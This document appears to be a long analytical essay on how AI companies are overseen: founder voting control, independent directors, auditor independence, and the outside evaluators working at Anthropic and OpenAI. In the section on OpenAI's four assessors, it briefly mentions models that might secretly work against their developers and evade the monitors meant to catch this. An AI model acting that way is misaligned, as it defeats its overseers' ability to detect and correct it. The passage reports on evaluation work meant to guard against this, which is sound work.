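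Musk can elect and remove these Class B directors, and fill their seats when they leave, as long as he has most of the Class B votes. He could therefore keep control of the board even if his share of the company's total vote fell below half, whereas Zuckerberg could not. For now, he can also choose who fills the remaining seats on the board, which has nine members according to Wang of Reuters.

SpaceX intends to use the exemptions for controlled companies. Fortune (2026) noted that these allow Musk to do without a nominating committee. SpaceX has also had directors with other ties to him. Antonio Gracias, for example, invested in both SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, and served on both boards.

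The rule on dismissal is more unusual. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a clause under which only a majority of Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Overseers of investment funds objected in a letter that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself for that to happen. Governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* said that boards usually keep formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, even where a founder has most of the votes.

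The power to dismiss a founder has some value even when he can reverse the decision. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he would have to replace them in public. SpaceX's directors can refuse to approve a plan, or resign and explain why, but they cannot dismiss Musk and force him to do the same.

### The case for founder control

Meta's board argues that the company's two share classes let the board and management focus on the long term. It also says that various studies, which it does not name, have found that companies with several share classes perform no worse.

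A shareholder proposal in the same proxy statement gives an example of the pressure Meta's board has in mind. The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, which wants every Meta share to have one vote, noted that Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after investors became alarmed about its AI spending. NorthStar considered this a failure of governance. But a chief executive who feared for his job might have cut the spending to please investors, whether or not the cut was wise, and Zuckerberg did not have to.

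As at Anthropic, such protection could let a founder delay a dangerous product, but it would equally help one who ignored a warning. Zuckerberg bears about 13.5% of any fall in Meta's value, so he has a strong reason to avoid mistakes that hurt shareholders, but a weaker one to avoid harm to other people.

The argument for protection is also stronger for a young company than for Meta, which has been listed since 2012. NorthStar asked Meta to phase out the extra votes within about seven years, the period the Council of Institutional Investors recommends. According to NorthStar, 88% of outside shareholders supported the idea in 2025, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg. Meta's board opposed the idea again in 2026. It also opposed a proposal to publish voting results by share class, which would show how many outside shareholders support each director.

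Shareholders who cannot replace directors can still sue them. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of claims that the board had failed in its oversight of user privacy. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a settlement does not change who chooses the board. Some companies let outside shareholders elect a few directors, who could object earlier.

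### Meta's Oversight Board

Technology companies have also set up outside bodies to review or advise on their decisions. The best known is the Oversight Board, which Meta, then called Facebook, created to review its decisions about users' posts. Meta is bound by the board's rulings on individual posts but not by its policy recommendations.

Facebook chose the four co-chairs of its Oversight Board in 2020, and the company and co-chairs together chose the other initial members. The company appointed the first trustees of the trust that funds the board and gave the trust $130 million. For later vacancies, a committee of board members selects candidates and the trustees formally appoint them. Meta, like anyone else, may suggest candidates. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions in cases.

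This appointment process resembles the one for Anthropic's trustees. Meta's remaining influence comes partly from funding, because the board will eventually need more money.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have often ruled against the company, which helped to choose them. In 2021, its first year of rulings, the board decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. This is good evidence that its members were willing to disagree with Meta. It does not mean that Meta was wrong 70% of the time, because the board chose a handful of cases from more than a million appeals and had reason to pick those where Meta's decision looked doubtful.

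Restoring one post also matters little to Meta, so the company has little reason to punish board members for it. The board has less power where more is at stake. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for changing major content rules "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in NorthStar's proposal, but it could not reverse the change. It also cannot stop the release of an AI model.

### Google's council of 2019

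Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019, lasted nine days. Its purpose was to advise on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. Google picked the eight members itself, without an outside body to nominate or approve them. They were to meet four times that year and could not block a product.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to another member, the head of a drone company. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, also a member, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

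The council failed before it could become too friendly to management, because many employees did not accept Google's choice of members and the company could not point to an agreed process to defend them. An outside nominating body might also have chosen James, since a council on public questions has reason to include conservatives, but Google could have defended that choice more easily and would have found it harder to reverse. Instead, Google could abolish the council as easily as it had created it. Meta would find it harder to abolish the Oversight Board, which has its own trust.

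### What published safety frameworks reveal about oversight

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most serious risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

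The criteria on risk governance covered board oversight, decision-making, internal challenge, audits, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on them. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 75%, so practices already in use would have closed most of the median company's shortfall.

The researchers concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. The frameworks often didn't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, which makes it hard for people outside a company to hold anyone responsible for failing to object.

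Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and they caution that this may differ from what companies do. A framework can leave out a committee that works well or describe one that never refuses anything. Meta's proxy statement, for example, reports that the committee overseeing compliance in generative AI met five times in 2025 and that the risk and strategy committee met twice, details that a reader of safety frameworks could miss. Neither the proxy statement nor a framework would show whether a director objected at those meetings. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two releases, and the public learned of this only because the committee's chair had to testify in court.

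## Directors appointed by someone other than management

Meta's nominating committee has no executives on it, but its members need Mark Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. Keeping an executive out of one stage of an appointment achieves little if that person controls a later one. The table therefore compares the main alternatives by who acts at each stage.

| Channel | Proposes | Elects | Renews | Removes |
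|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nominating committee (US) | Independent directors | Shareholders | The committee, then shareholders | Shareholders |
| Minority list (Italy) | Shareholders with a small stake | Shareholders, with at least one seat for the runner-up list | Shareholders, in a new list vote | Shareholders |
| External director (Israel) | Usually the board | Shareholders, with minority approval | Minority shareholders can do it alone | Shareholders with minority approval, or a court, for cause |
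| Activist investor | The investor | Shareholders, or the board in a settlement | Shareholders, usually from the board's slate | Shareholders |
| Employee representative (Germany) | Employees and unions | Employees | Employees | Employees |
| Outside trust | Trustees | Trustees | Trustees | Trustees |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example of the last channel, although one of its nominees now needs the consent of a committee inside the company. Public officials can also fill a post themselves, as two attorneys general did when they named the first chair of OpenAI's safety committee.

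### Taking the chief executive off the nominating committee

When the 2003 exchange rules made independent nominating committees compulsory at most listed American companies, some companies already had them. Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, used this difference to test whether the committee affects how boards treat a failing chief executive. They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. In 2001, 69% of these lacked a fully independent nominating committee and 25% lacked an independent majority on the board. They matched noncompliant companies with compliant ones by industry and features such as size and the chief executive's tenure, and compared how the two groups changed.

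At the companies that had to change their committees, chief executives' jobs came to depend more on results. Before the rules, a company whose share return was 20 percentage points below the market's was about 1.7 percentage points more likely to dismiss its chief executive than one whose return was 23 points above it. Allowing for the change at companies that already complied, Guo and Masulis found that this gap widened by about 2 points after the rules. That is a large increase, because boards in the sample dismissed only about 2% of chief executives a year.

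Dismissals also became more responsive to share returns after the rules at companies that already had a majority of independent directors but lacked an independent nominating committee. These were 61% of the 925 companies with an independent majority. Among all companies without an independent nominating committee, the increase was larger where the chief executive had sat on the nominating committee, though this difference was clear for share returns but not for earnings. The rules on audit and pay committees had no detectable effect, so a general tightening of corporate governance is unlikely to explain the results.

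Among the worst-performing third of companies, forced departures rose from 4.5% to 6.4% a year at those that had to change their nominating committees, but fell from 6.2% to 3.6% at those that did not. More than half of the gap that opened between the groups therefore came from companies the rule didn't affect. Guo and Masulis suggest that boards may have become more reluctant to dismiss anyone during the financial crisis. Their estimate is sound if the crisis would have had the same effect on both groups, but too high if it mainly affected the companies that already complied.

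Coles and colleagues used the same reforms and got an apparently opposite result. Co-option at the affected companies seemed to weaken the link between poor returns and dismissal. Both findings could be true. Guo and Masulis measured the average change at companies that had to comply, where independent directors replaced executives and people with business ties. Coles and colleagues measured how the link varied with co-option. A new independent director may be stricter than an insider but more lenient than an independent director who joined before the chief executive took office. The two teams also identified dismissals differently, one using press reports and age, the other using age alone. Guo and Masulis's estimate is firmer because the other was only borderline significant.

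Controlled companies are exempt from the rule on nominating committees. A study summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) concludes that letting these companies opt out of board reforms harms investors. But founders would keep their votes even with an independent committee, so some countries have changed how directors are elected.

### List voting in Italy

Most Italian listed companies have a dominant shareholder, who could fill every seat under ordinary majority voting. Since a 2005 reform, the law has reserved at least one seat for a candidate from another group. Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016), in *Dissenting Directors*, describe how this works:

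1. Before the shareholders' meeting, any shareholder or group with a large enough stake can present a list of candidates in a fixed order. The threshold is generally 1% to 2% of the shares, depending on the company's size.
2. All shareholders vote on the lists.
3. The list with the most votes fills every seat except a reserved minimum, which is usually one. A company can reserve more in its bylaws.
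4. The runner-up list fills the reserved seats. It is disqualified if the people who presented it, voted for it or appear on it have connections to the winning side, which stops a dominant shareholder from running a decoy.

A shareholder with 45% of the votes might present one list of board candidates, and a group of funds with 16% might present another. If the first list gets 53% of the votes cast and the second gets 20%, the funds get at least one director on a board of nine. Directors generally serve three years, and then shareholders vote on lists again.

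Investment funds usually organise the second list through their trade association, Assogestioni. In 2015 institutional investors had an average of 2.3 directors at large companies and 1.3 at small ones. Their list sometimes beats the dominant shareholder's, but they still take only a few seats because they propose few candidates. They might propose two people for a board of twelve so that regulators do not treat them as controlling the company.

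Italian companies do not have to publish how each director voted. Marchetti and colleagues searched company filings and press articles from 2003 to early 2016 for independent directors who had openly disagreed with their boards. They found 54 instances: 23 votes against a proposal, 26 resignations and five abstentions. For comparison, they collected 73 instances in which independent directors had resigned or abstained without any conflict. Minority shareholders had appointed 42.5% of the directors who disagreed and 5.4% of those in the comparison group.

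The difference is too large to dismiss, but it does not show how often minority-appointed directors object. The comparison leaves out everyone who stayed on the board and voted with the majority. The conflicts also happened at larger companies, where funds have more directors and journalists pay more attention. A better test would compare the votes of all the independent directors on the same boards, as Jiang and colleagues did in China.

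The subjects of the dissent fit the idea that these directors protect outside investors. Ten of the 23 votes against a proposal concerned related-party transactions, deals between a company and people or businesses close to it. A dominant shareholder could use such a deal to take money from the other shareholders. Dissenters were better paid than the comparison group (about €113,000 a year against €45,000), and fewer of them served under a chief executive who chaired the board. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that well-paid directors have better alternatives and so feel freer to speak, although larger companies also tend to pay more.

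### External directors in Israel

Israel's Companies Law reserves seats for "external directors", but it gives minority shareholders a say over candidates instead of a list of their own. The main rules work as follows:

1. A public company must ordinarily have at least two external directors. A candidate cannot have had work or business ties to the company or its controlling shareholder in the previous two years.
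2. The candidate needs a majority of all votes cast. The candidate also needs a majority among shareholders who do not control the company and have no personal interest in the appointment. The second condition falls away if opponents within that group hold no more than 2% of the company's votes.
3. An external director serves three years and can normally serve two more terms. A shareholder with at least 1% of the votes can propose another term, and so can the director. The controlling shareholder's votes then do not count.
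4. Shareholders can remove the director early only for losing the required qualifications or breaching the duty of loyalty. They need the same double majority as for an appointment. A court can also remove the director.
5. For two years after the director leaves, neither the company nor its controlling shareholder can employ them or give them paid work.

Under the Israeli rule, minority shareholders can reject a candidate at the first appointment but usually cannot choose one, because the controlling shareholder can vote down anyone they propose. They have more power at renewal, when they can reappoint a director against the controlling shareholder's wishes. A director who wants a second term therefore has a reason to satisfy the minority. In China, by contrast, hope of reappointment may have kept first-term directors quiet.

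### Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that other countries should give public investors similar powers. Both worked on reforms of Israeli company law, so they know the system well but are not neutral judges of it. Their argument starts with American rules, which limit a chief executive's informal influence over nominations because it might make directors too lenient. A controlling shareholder has far more influence and can elect and drop every director, yet courts still rely on those directors to police the shareholder's deals.

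One proposal for companies with a controlling shareholder would give some board seats to "enhanced-independence" directors, who would answer at least partly to public investors. At a minimum, investors could veto decisions on these directors' first appointment, re-election and early removal, so the controlling shareholder could not install a director they rejected or remove one they wanted to keep. A stronger version would let investors choose the directors, or decide on re-election and removal by themselves.

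If investors can only veto director candidates, a controlling shareholder can keep proposing mild ones until investors accept one. A right to elect a director lets investors seat a determined critic, but a small group with its own agenda might also win the seat.

Bebchuk and Hamdani would limit these directors' special role to "conflicted decisions", in which the controlling shareholder's interests differ substantially from those of other investors. They give the example of Google's 2012 plan to create nonvoting shares, which let the company raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated the terms. The committee's approval would have been more credible if outside shareholders had elected two of its members or had been able to veto them. The new directors would have no special power over ordinary business strategy and would hold only a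 small share of the board's seats.

This limit matters for AI companies. When SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk had interests on both sides, so these directors would review that kind of deal. They might not review the release of a dangerous model, because the founder and the public investors could both profit from it while other people bore the harm. Extending the proposal to safety would require a different list of decisions and probably a different group of voters, since investors would be an odd choice to protect the people harmed.

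The proposal has influenced later scholarship more than American law. Strampelli (2021), in *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, found it persuasive and extended it with comparisons between countries, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) also built on it. Bebchuk and Hamdani had hoped that Delaware's courts would defer to independent directors only if public investors had a say in choosing them. Instead, a new Delaware law lets most conflicted deals go ahead once two independent directors approve them, even if the controlling shareholder selected both, according to guests on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance.

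### Directors whom activist investors put forward

An activist investor, often a hedge fund, buys part of a company and presses it to change. Activists can run their own candidates in a contested election, but boards often settle by offering them a seat or two. A settlement gives the sitting directors some say over who joins, so management may still influence the choice. Activists cannot force a director onto the board of a company like Meta, where no rival candidate can win without the founder's votes.

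*The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors* (Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, 2023) covers 3,259 activist campaigns from 2004 to 2016 and 1,623 directors who joined boards as a result. After these directors joined, the companies changed chief executives more often, sold more businesses and made fewer acquisitions. They also invested less, borrowed more and paid out more to shareholders. Share prices rose by about 1% more than expected when an activist director joined. Where the director was affiliated with the activist, the company's return on assets was 3.2 percentage points higher over the next five years.

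These results are hard to interpret because activists pick their targets. They won seats more often at companies whose shares had done badly, and some of those companies would have recovered anyway. *Activist directors* (2014), an earlier version of the work, found that most of the changes were larger when activists gained a seat than when they campaigned without one. *Activist-appointed Directors* (2021) likewise reports a larger rise in company value after activists' nominees joined than after the board's own nominees did, beyond the effect of a campaign without a seat. These comparisons make it less likely that the campaign alone explains the changes, but activists may also win seats mainly where change was already likely.

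Directors who benefit shareholders may harm other people. *Activist board members can be a boon for shareholders*, from the Strategic Management Society, describes a study by Brian Connelly and colleagues, who found that activist directors tend to make managers more short-sighted and that reports of harm to other stakeholders increase. The directors in these studies actively opposed management, but on behalf of investors rather than customers or the public.

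### Directors whom employees elect

German companies have a supervisory board, separate from management, which appoints and dismisses the top executives. Employees elect a third of its members at most companies with more than 500 workers in Germany, and half at those with more than 2,000. Where employees elect half the board, the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Employee representatives usually work for the executives they oversee, so German law forbids employers to penalise them for what they do on the board.

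*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a change in these rules to study their effect. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats. The government then dropped this requirement for newly founded small corporations but kept it for existing ones. Companies that incorporated just before and just after the change were otherwise similar, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the employees' seats.

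The researchers found no effect on wages. Investment was, if anything, higher at companies with employee directors, which counts against the fear that workers would use their seats to take money out of the business. This is stronger causal evidence than the activist studies provide, because whether a company had employee directors depended on a date set in law. But the study did not measure dismissals or recorded objections, so it does not show whether employee directors are stricter with executives. They held only a third of the seats and might have objected often but been outvoted.

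Employees know things about a company that executives may not tell the board, such as which safety problems worry their colleagues. But they also share some of management's interests, especially if they own shares or expect to lose their jobs when growth slows. Directors elected by the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave with Sam Altman in 2023 would probably have voted to keep him.

### Objecting more and deciding better

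A recorded vote against a proposal usually means the dissenting director failed to persuade the board. If the director had persuaded colleagues beforehand, the board would have changed or dropped the plan, and nobody outside would have known. Counts of dissent can therefore show that directors are willing to object, but they miss the most effective objections.

Share prices provide only limited evidence. Marchetti and colleagues found that prices fell by about 0.7% when an independent director voted against a proposal, and by 1% when minority shareholders had appointed that director. Investors may have learned from the vote that the board was making a mistake, or they may have disliked the conflict. Prices rose by 2.7% when directors resigned in protest, perhaps because investors expected wider changes. Each figure is based on 19 cases or fewer, and other news about the companies may have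 affected prices on the same days.

Guo and Masulis found that boards with independent nominating committees became quicker to dismiss chief executives after poor results, but a quicker dismissal can be a mistake if the results were bad luck. They note that the change could even cost shareholders money if the board lost good advice. They cite Duchin and others, who used the same reforms and found that independent directors improved performance at companies that outsiders can easily understand and worsened it at companies that they can't. Developers of advanced AI probably belong to the second group, since judging a model's risks takes expertise and access that few outsiders have.

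A study by Knyazeva and others, also cited by Guo and Masulis, is more encouraging. Companies near many qualified candidates find it easier to recruit independent directors, whatever the state of the business. Using this difference, the researchers found that more independent boards made dismissals more responsive to performance and improved the company's results. They left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit nationally, so the finding may not apply to businesses the size of Meta.

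### Designing the post

A director from an outside channel may still fail to restrain executives, and most of the remedies have a cost.

Executives who cannot choose a director may try to influence whoever does. Italy's ban on connected lists and Israel's exclusion of the controlling shareholder's votes guard against this. Such rules depend on someone finding the hidden ties, and they give more power to shareholders who may not use it well. Bebchuk and Hamdani discuss objections that public investors may be too passive to choose good directors, or that a few may use the seats for their own ends. Requiring a minimum stake to propose candidates prevents some frivolous nominations, but it also excludes small shareholders from proposing anyone. A trust has a simpler problem, which is that the company usually picks the first trustees.

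A chief executive may tell an unfriendly board less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, and directors then have nothing specific to object to. A right to inspect records, question staff privately and hire advisers at the company's expense would make them less dependent on the chief executive's goodwill. It would also increase the risk of leaks, and managers might put less in writing. Directors who represent employees partly solve the problem without new staff, since colleagues can tell them what is happening.

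A lone independent director may achieve little if colleagues can outvote them. In the earlier model, an overseer objects only when the expected benefit exceeds the personal loss from objecting. Suppose a plan could do harm of 10 and the director has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. Even if objecting brings a personal loss of only 0.5, the director will object only when the probability of harm is above 50%. An overseer whose objection was sure to work would have the same threshold with a personal loss of 5. Being outvoted therefore removes most of the benefit of the director's independence.

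Giving outside-appointed directors a veto over certain decisions would bring that threshold down to 5%. But they could also block good plans, out of caution or to win concessions on something else, so the list of decisions has to be short and clear. A less drastic option is to appoint at least two such directors, who can support each other. In Italy, open conflict became more common after 2010, and fewer of the independent directors involved were acting alone.

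Italian law also gives directors a reason to object even when they expect to be outvoted. Directors who were not negligent can avoid liability for a harmful decision by having their dissent recorded promptly in the minutes and informing the head of the company's statutory auditors. Resigning does not give the same protection. The rule may also lead directors to record doubts to protect themselves instead of trying to change the plan.

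An appointment free of management's influence loses much of its value if management decides whether the director stays. A single long term, say six years, with removal only for serious misconduct, avoids this, but it also protects a lazy or mistaken director and forces an able one to leave when the term ends. The Israeli approach allows renewal and gives the decision to minority shareholders, which holds directors to account but can make them cautious about upsetting those shareholders. Under either system, executives could still reward a director with a later job at the company, which election rules don't cover. Banning such jobs prevents this but may put off candidates who need the work.

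Long service can weaken directors' independence even when management does not decide whether they are renewed. Italy's corporate governance code generally stops treating directors as independent once they have served nine of the past twelve years. A minority shareholders' seat could also pass to the majority when an Italian director resigns, because the rest of the board can normally choose a replacement to serve until the next shareholders' meeting. A company can avoid this by appointing the next person from the list on which the departing director was elected, but that person may no longer be available, and the shareholders who proposed them may have sold their shares.

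**Loyalty to the appointer.** Critics object that such directors would serve whoever chose them instead of the company. Under Italian law, directors owe the same duties to all shareholders, regardless of whose list they were elected from, but Marchetti and colleagues think directors inevitably feel closer to the people who elected them. The Italian funds try to limit this by nominating only candidates who are independent of both the funds and the company, and who promise not to take an executive job at the company. This independence gives candidates less reason to favour the funds, but it also weakens their incentive to work hard on the funds' behalf.

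The same objection applies to directors chosen by a chief executive or founder. If management chose most of a board, adding two directors chosen by someone else gives the board a second point of view. If one outside group chose the whole board, the directors would just be loyal to that group instead of to management.

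## Auditors and evaluators chosen by the company they examine

Auditors and evaluators mostly report what they find, and the directors who vote on a company's decisions rely on those reports, as do regulators and the public. Even a board that management had no part in choosing can approve a dangerous plan if the report it relies on is wrong. Companies usually hire and pay their own examiners, so an examiner who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

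### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit regular audits by private firms, and the plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

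1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold the money.
3. Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did, so the auditors reported at most about one violator in eight.

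Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Their more honest reports to the regulator also led the plants to cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate appointment

The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together. A simple model shows why this makes the effect of appointment hard to separate. An auditor gains from a false report when

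R > q × P

where R is the value of the future work an honest report would lose, q is the chance that someone catches a false report, and P is what being caught would cost the auditor.

Suppose an auditor gains 10 by filing a false report for the plant that hired it. If nobody checks, the auditor is better off lying. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally reduces that gain to about zero, because the plant can no longer reward or punish the auditor. Even a small chance of being caught is then enough to keep the auditor honest. But back-checks might have worked alone. If they catch a quarter of false reports and an auditor who is caught loses 60, the expected loss from lying is 15, which is more than the gain of 10. The auditor would then report honestly even if the plant still did the hiring.

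The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked, and that auditors whom companies choose and pay can be badly unreliable when few people check them. It does not show how much of the improvement would have occurred if the plants had lost only the power to choose their auditors. Random assignment also stops plants from seeking out lenient auditors, an effect the model leaves out.

### Who hires financial auditors in the United States

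American lawmakers made a more modest change to financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor earning such fees could lose a lot of business by annoying the client's executives, who in practice chose the auditor at many companies.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the board's independent audit committee responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, setting the fee and overseeing the work. The auditor reports directly to the committee. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and limited how long one partner can lead an audit. It created a public body to inspect audit firms, and these inspections are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

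The remedy is partial because the company still pays the auditor, and the same firm can keep the work for decades. Finance executives deal with the auditor every day and can tell the committee which firm they prefer. The committee may also be close to the chief executive, like the co-opted audit committees that Cassell and colleagues linked to misstated accounts.

### METR at Anthropic

AI developers have no equivalent of the financial auditor's long-established role. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

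A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that the six team members had company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

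Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms seem to have required some bargaining. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report from earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

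Anthropic has less financial influence over METR than a client has over its accounting firm. METR is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, although those companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR would not lose a fee by writing a harsh report, but it could lose the access it needs to do this kind of work.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out. METR's right to publish partly answers the objection, since Anthropic cannot suppress a finding METR has already made, but it does not guarantee METR the access to make another. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its supervisors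 or send them away. Anthropic would lose public trust by dismissing METR, and while people are paying attention, that may protect the team better than any clause in its contract.

Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether, because most people who know how to test these models have trained, worked or socialised with the people who build them.

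Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio therefore could gain from making a good impression, much as a first-term director in China has reason to think about reappointment. Anthropic is also working with the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

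### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will test the systems that monitor models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

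Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four were credible choices but that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. That refusal suggests its leaders value their independence. Still, an organisation that the company might buy can hope for a reward that an ordinary auditor cannot, and a rule against owning shares in the company would not remove that incentive.

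OpenAI picks the assessors and also controls much of what they examine. Apollo's agreement covers particular claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees to whom Apollo may speak, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR. An employee is unlikely to take a complaint about management to the assessors on those terms.

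Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem completely, though readers may learn only that evidence is missing, not what it was.

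Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but the terms give assessors much less access than Altman promised in September, as Mowshowitz also concluded.

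Apollo's team of six is due to stay for only four months, so renewal is a concern from the start, and Apollo has called the pilot a first step towards broader access. In the earlier model, R is large for an organisation that hopes to be invited back. Apollo also has a reputation with other developers and with governments, which it could damage by publishing a report that later proved too favourable.

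Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on candid staff would learn less.

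### The auditor in the White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its safety controls operate as intended. Each also agreed to appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee that work, receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

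Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and sets up no common auditor appointed by the government, so each company can choose its own. The board committee resembles the audit committee in American financial law, except that the companies promised it would oversee the auditor but not that it would do the hiring. A chief executive could select the evaluator, agree the scope and the fee, and then have the evaluator report to independent directors who had no part in those decisions.

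Giving the committee the power to hire and dismiss would be an easy improvement at companies whose directors are reasonably independent. It would achieve less at Meta, or at xAI's parent SpaceX, where the founder's votes decide who can sit on the committee. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies being examined will help define a good examination.

OpenAI has said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, since the accord does not require employee-like access. Altman made a considerably stronger promise 17 days before the signing.

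### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require audits of developers of the most advanced AI. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety.

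The developer still hires the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary written before the governor signed the bill, says that the auditor's only financial interest in the developer can be payment for the audit, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also receive the materials it reasonably needs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law includes screening for conflicts of interest and rules on publishing the report.

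The rule on payment stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it does not by itself stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the following year. An auditor with one large client could care more about keeping that client than about any difference in this year's fee. Gujarat's plants also did not need to pay openly for each false reading, because they could hire another auditor. A contract for several years, or a requirement that the developer publicly explain why it replaced an auditor, would weaken this threat.

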